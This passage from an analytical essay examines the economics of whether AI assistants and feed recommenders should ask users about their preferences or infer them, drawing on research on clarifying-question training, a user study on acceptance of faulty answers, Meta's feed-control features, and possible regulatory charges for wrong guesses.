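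These savings go mostly to the company, because the user still has to read the question and reply. Asking takes users less effort only if an assistant can learn as much from fewer or easier questions. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) reports progress on this in auctions where people bid for combinations of goods. Each bidder had an AI proxy that asked them questions in plain language and then dealt with the auctioneer. The auctions reached nearly efficient results with as little as a fifth of the queries that a classical method needed.

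### Easy questions that stand in for hard ones

People can't always answer the question an assistant most needs to ask. Someone who wants help with an email may not know how formal it should be, but can easily say whether it should open with a greeting. That answer also suggests how long and how polite the rest should be. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models when such proxy questions are worthwhile.

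In the model, a user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences, such as whether to visit each of ten places on a trip. Users fall into two groups with opposite tastes, but each preference has a probability $p$ of differing from the group's. The assistant knows these proportions but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about $k$ preferences, guesses the rest and gets $B$ of them wrong. A question costs the user as much as a wrong guess, so the user's score is

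$$U = n - k - B$$

With ten preferences, two groups of equal size and a $p$ of 10%, an assistant that asks nothing gets half its guesses wrong, and the user scores 5. If it asks one question and guesses the other nine preferences to match the answer, it makes $9 \times 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 1.62$ mistakes on average, and the score rises to 7.38. A second question lowers the score to 6.56, because asking it subtracts 1 point and doesn't make the remaining guesses more accurate. If $p$ is 40%, one answer predicts the other preferences so poorly that even the first question isn't worth asking.

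The result changes if 90% of users belong to one group. An assistant that treats everyone as a member of that group averages one mistake for members and nine for everyone else, or 1.8 overall. Asking one question and following the answer would average 1.62 mistakes for both groups, but the average score would fall from 8.2 to 7.38 after subtracting the penalty for asking. An assistant that maximises the average score will therefore never ask, and one traveller in ten will get an itinerary that is almost entirely wrong.

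Park and colleagues also used real data on how 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. When each question carried 0.3 times the penalty of a wrong guess, asking about four kinds gave the best average result. As the researchers gave more weight to the people the system served worst, the best number to ask about rose to nine and then ten. Cheaper questions may therefore do little for people with unusual tastes if a company looks only at averages.

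Proxy questions also depend on inference. An assistant can infer nine preferences from one answer only if it already has information about which preferences tend to go together, and companies often get that information from other users' behaviour.

### Training models to ask

Language models usually need training to ask good clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) describe a method called CIGAsk in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* and test it on questions about financial tables and other material. One question asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. During training, the model could ask a simulated user which year they meant.

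The method rewards the model for a correct final answer and adds two further rewards. One measures how much the user's reply helped. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it, and the reward is proportional to

$$\log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{reply}) - \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{no reply})$$

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the difference is about 1.39. If a vague question gets a useless reply, the difference is close to zero. The other reward trains the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

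Before this training, a 7-billion-parameter version trained only on example conversations never asked for clarification. Afterwards, it asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Only about 16% of requests in this collection are ambiguous, so at those rates, 1,000 requests would lead to about 140 necessary interruptions and 218 unnecessary ones.

The training took about 22 hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, that comes to about $530, plus the cost of running the simulated user. The cost of training therefore can't be what stops a large company from building an assistant that asks.

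In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask about the details that matter most to the result. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request for an image. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what it asked. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

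When allowed one question per missing detail, the original model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the training improved the model's questions but not its guesses.

The researchers then tested both models with 76 people. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered questions until they wanted to stop. The trained model's questions improved the image's similarity to the photograph almost twice as much as the other model's, although both improvements were small.

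People also answered fewer questions with the trained model, 2.81 per image compared with 4.90, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The conversations contained more words because each question and answer was longer. Some people may have stopped earlier because the long questions tired them, but they still got better images in less time. The trained model generated about half as much text, including its private reasoning, so asking better questions also reduced the company's computing costs.

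People in this experiment could look at exactly what they wanted, but the woman going to New York doesn't have a picture of her ideal hotel. A model that is good at recovering known details may not help her discover that she wants to stay near her sister. In the simulated tests, the trained model also stopped too early when it could choose how many questions to ask, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details on average.

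### Satisfied users who check less

A good question can still have a bad side effect. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, an assistant gave 180 people three recommendations each, two of which broke a requirement in the person's brief. For instance, a person who needed a smart lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves. The assistant would recommend a lock that they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

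| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt it understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Pointed out the fault in a faulty answer | 38% | 30% |

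The difference in the last row could be due to chance. Acceptance rose by about the same amount for correct and faulty answers, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept answers in general, without making them much worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones.

People were most likely to miss a fault in the part of the plan that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with a fault there, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. They may have felt that the matter was settled, or liked seeing their own choice in the answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants check their own work more carefully on the points they have asked about.

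Only 17% of the people who answered questions in the study agreed that doing so took extra effort, although they were being paid for their time. If questions make customers happier, a company that measures satisfaction has a reason to ask even when the answers barely improve its recommendations. The company may not notice the extra mistakes, because fewer people complain about them.

### What companies have built

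Some AI companies already build questions into assistants that do long tasks. Zheng and colleagues cite documentation for OpenAI's deep research, which searches the web at length before writing a report, and for Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Neither company appears to have published how often its assistants ask or how many users answer.

The cost of mistakes may explain why clarifying questions are common before long tasks. Suppose a research report costs the company $1 in computing power, and a wrong guess about what the user wants means redoing it. If asking a question costs the company 10 cents in lost business, it should ask unless it is at least 90% sure. If a chat reply costs only 1 cent to redo, asking the same question would always cost more than guessing wrong.

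Social media companies have let users state their preferences without being asked. In December 2025, Instagram launched Your Algorithm, which shows people an AI-written summary of the topics that seem to interest them and lets them type what they want to see more or less of. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes the feature's expansion from Reels, the app's short videos, to the whole app by June 2026. Some posts now carry a label, such as "From Running", that shows which interest led to the recommendation.

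On Threads, another of Meta's social networks, users can write a public post that begins with "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see, such as more posts about podcasts. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request changes their feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Search Engine Land notes that TikTok introduced a tool for managing topics before Instagram did.

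Meta's only published usage figure comes from its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), in which its finance chief said that Facebook's version, Shape Your Feed, had kept over 80% of the users who engaged with it. She didn't say over what period, or how many people had tried it. The feature would have kept about 16 million people if 1% of Facebook's 2 billion daily users had tried it, and about 320 million if 20% had. Social Media Today expected most people to ignore Instagram's controls, and pointed out that this would suit Meta, since AI-recommended Reels were driving its growth in engagement.

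Meta has made the controls somewhat easier to use. In January 2026, Instagram asked people to name three interests they wanted to see more of that year, according to The Keyword's *Instagram expands Reels algorithm controls to all English-speaking users* (2026). In June, it tested shortcuts for adjusting recommendations while browsing, according to Mangalam's *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations* (2026).

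These features partly fit the cost explanation, because they appeared once language models could interpret typed requests cheaply. But the cost of asking doesn't explain their limits. Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users of Your Algorithm can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Instagram already knows which accounts those are, so this should be one of the easiest requests to grant. Dear Algo's three-day limit makes sense for a request about a basketball game, but someone who wants fewer posts about dieting would have to repeat the request in public every three days.

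### Inference is getting cheaper too

Language models also help companies guess what users want. On the same call, Meta said that a language model now analyses features such as topic and tone in every public Reel and feed post on Instagram. A new ranking system for Reels draws on more of each user's history, which PYMNTS's *Meta's AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag* describes as longer records of what each person watches, clicks and skips. Meta called the system the largest improvement to Reels ranking from a single release and said it raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

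Companies also use the same data to earn money from advertisers. Meta said that models analysing people's ordinary activity together with their responses to ads had helped raise ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7%.

Cheaper inference can cancel out the effect of cheaper questions. In the hotel example, a company that loses 0.2 by asking will guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a language model halves that loss, the threshold rises to 75%, and an assistant that is 60% sure will start to ask. But if the model also finds enough in the woman's old messages to make the assistant 80% sure, the assistant will keep guessing. A company that still doesn't ask may therefore be responding to costs as the economic argument predicts.

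Companies can also combine asking with inferring. Instagram can act on a request for "funny videos about allotments" because it has already used a model to identify what its videos are about. Its recommender can then combine this clear statement of interest with years of viewing records. In both Your Algorithm and ChatGPT's memory summary, the company first makes guesses about the user, and the user then corrects them.

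A fairer test of the cost explanation would look at cases where asking got cheaper but guessing didn't improve. New users are one example, because a company has little history from which to guess their preferences. If companies asked new users more questions as language models improved, but not long-standing users, cost was probably why they hadn't asked more before. If they asked neither group more, the reason was more likely something other than cost.

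### Remedies that would change the incentive

Letting users inspect and correct inferences is the remedy companies have adopted most readily. It helps the people who use it, but it can make guessing more attractive to the company. If a quick correction halves the loss from a wrong hotel from 0.8 to 0.4, the confidence at which the traveller would prefer a guess to a question falls from 87.5% to 75%. That is reasonable if she sees the mistake before the assistant books the hotel, but she may not notice a wrong inference about her taste in videos for years.

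Corrections also put the work on users, and the company would get it free. If each of Instagram's 2 billion daily users spent one minute a month checking their summary, that would total 400 million hours a year.

Periodic surveys would take far less of people's time. A large platform could get 10,000 answers a month by sending a question to 100,000 randomly chosen users, if one in ten replied. At 20 seconds for an answer and three seconds to dismiss the question, users would spend about 1,600 hours a year in total. The result would be accurate to within about one percentage point, provided the people who replied were typical. A company with 5,000 users would need about 385 answers even to get within five points, so at the same reply rate it would have to interrupt more than three quarters of its users.

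*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) describes how to choose each survey question based on earlier answers, and warns that people may decline to answer or give answers that don't match their preferences. A company can also choose a convenient question, as Meta did by asking about people's interests instead of their ideals. A legal requirement would have to specify the question and the sample, and bad results would need consequences. Without them, the company would learn that its guesses were poor but have no new reason to improve them.

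Charging companies for wrong guesses is the only one of these remedies that directly raises the threshold for guessing. In Park and colleagues' example with two equal groups, one question prevents 3.38 mistakes per user. If asking costs the company 1 and each mistake costs it 0.2, asking prevents only about 0.68 in mistake costs, so the company guesses. An extra charge of 0.1 per mistake raises that saving to just over 1, so the company asks.

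The same charge would do almost nothing for people with unusual tastes. When 90% of users belong to one group, asking a question prevents only 0.18 mistakes per user on average, so the charge would have to reach about 5.6 per mistake before the company asked. It would have to rise steeply for the users the company served worst, who are also the hardest to identify from outside.

Individual refunds encourage false claims, which a regulator could avoid by surveying a random sample of customers and charging the company for the estimated total number of mistakes. Suppose a travel site makes a million bookings a year, and 200 of 1,000 customers surveyed say they got the wrong kind of hotel. At 40 cents per mistake, the site would owe about $80,000, give or take $10,000 for sampling error. Customers wouldn't receive the money, so they would have no financial reason to lie, although they still wouldn't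 have seen the alternatives.

A company that paid for every wrong guess but not for its users' time might also ask too many questions, as Cursor's Composer did. But users who got tired of the questions could leave.

The largest change to a feed so far has come from a lawsuit. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it had failed to protect teenagers. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that from December, teenagers in the United States will be able to choose a feed that shows only accounts they follow, newest first. Parents who supervise an account can make this feed the default. Teenagers can thus avoid inference, but Instagram still does not have to ask them what they want. Those who choose the new feed give up recommendations they might have liked, and the settlement does not change Meta's incentives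 for everyone who keeps the usual one.
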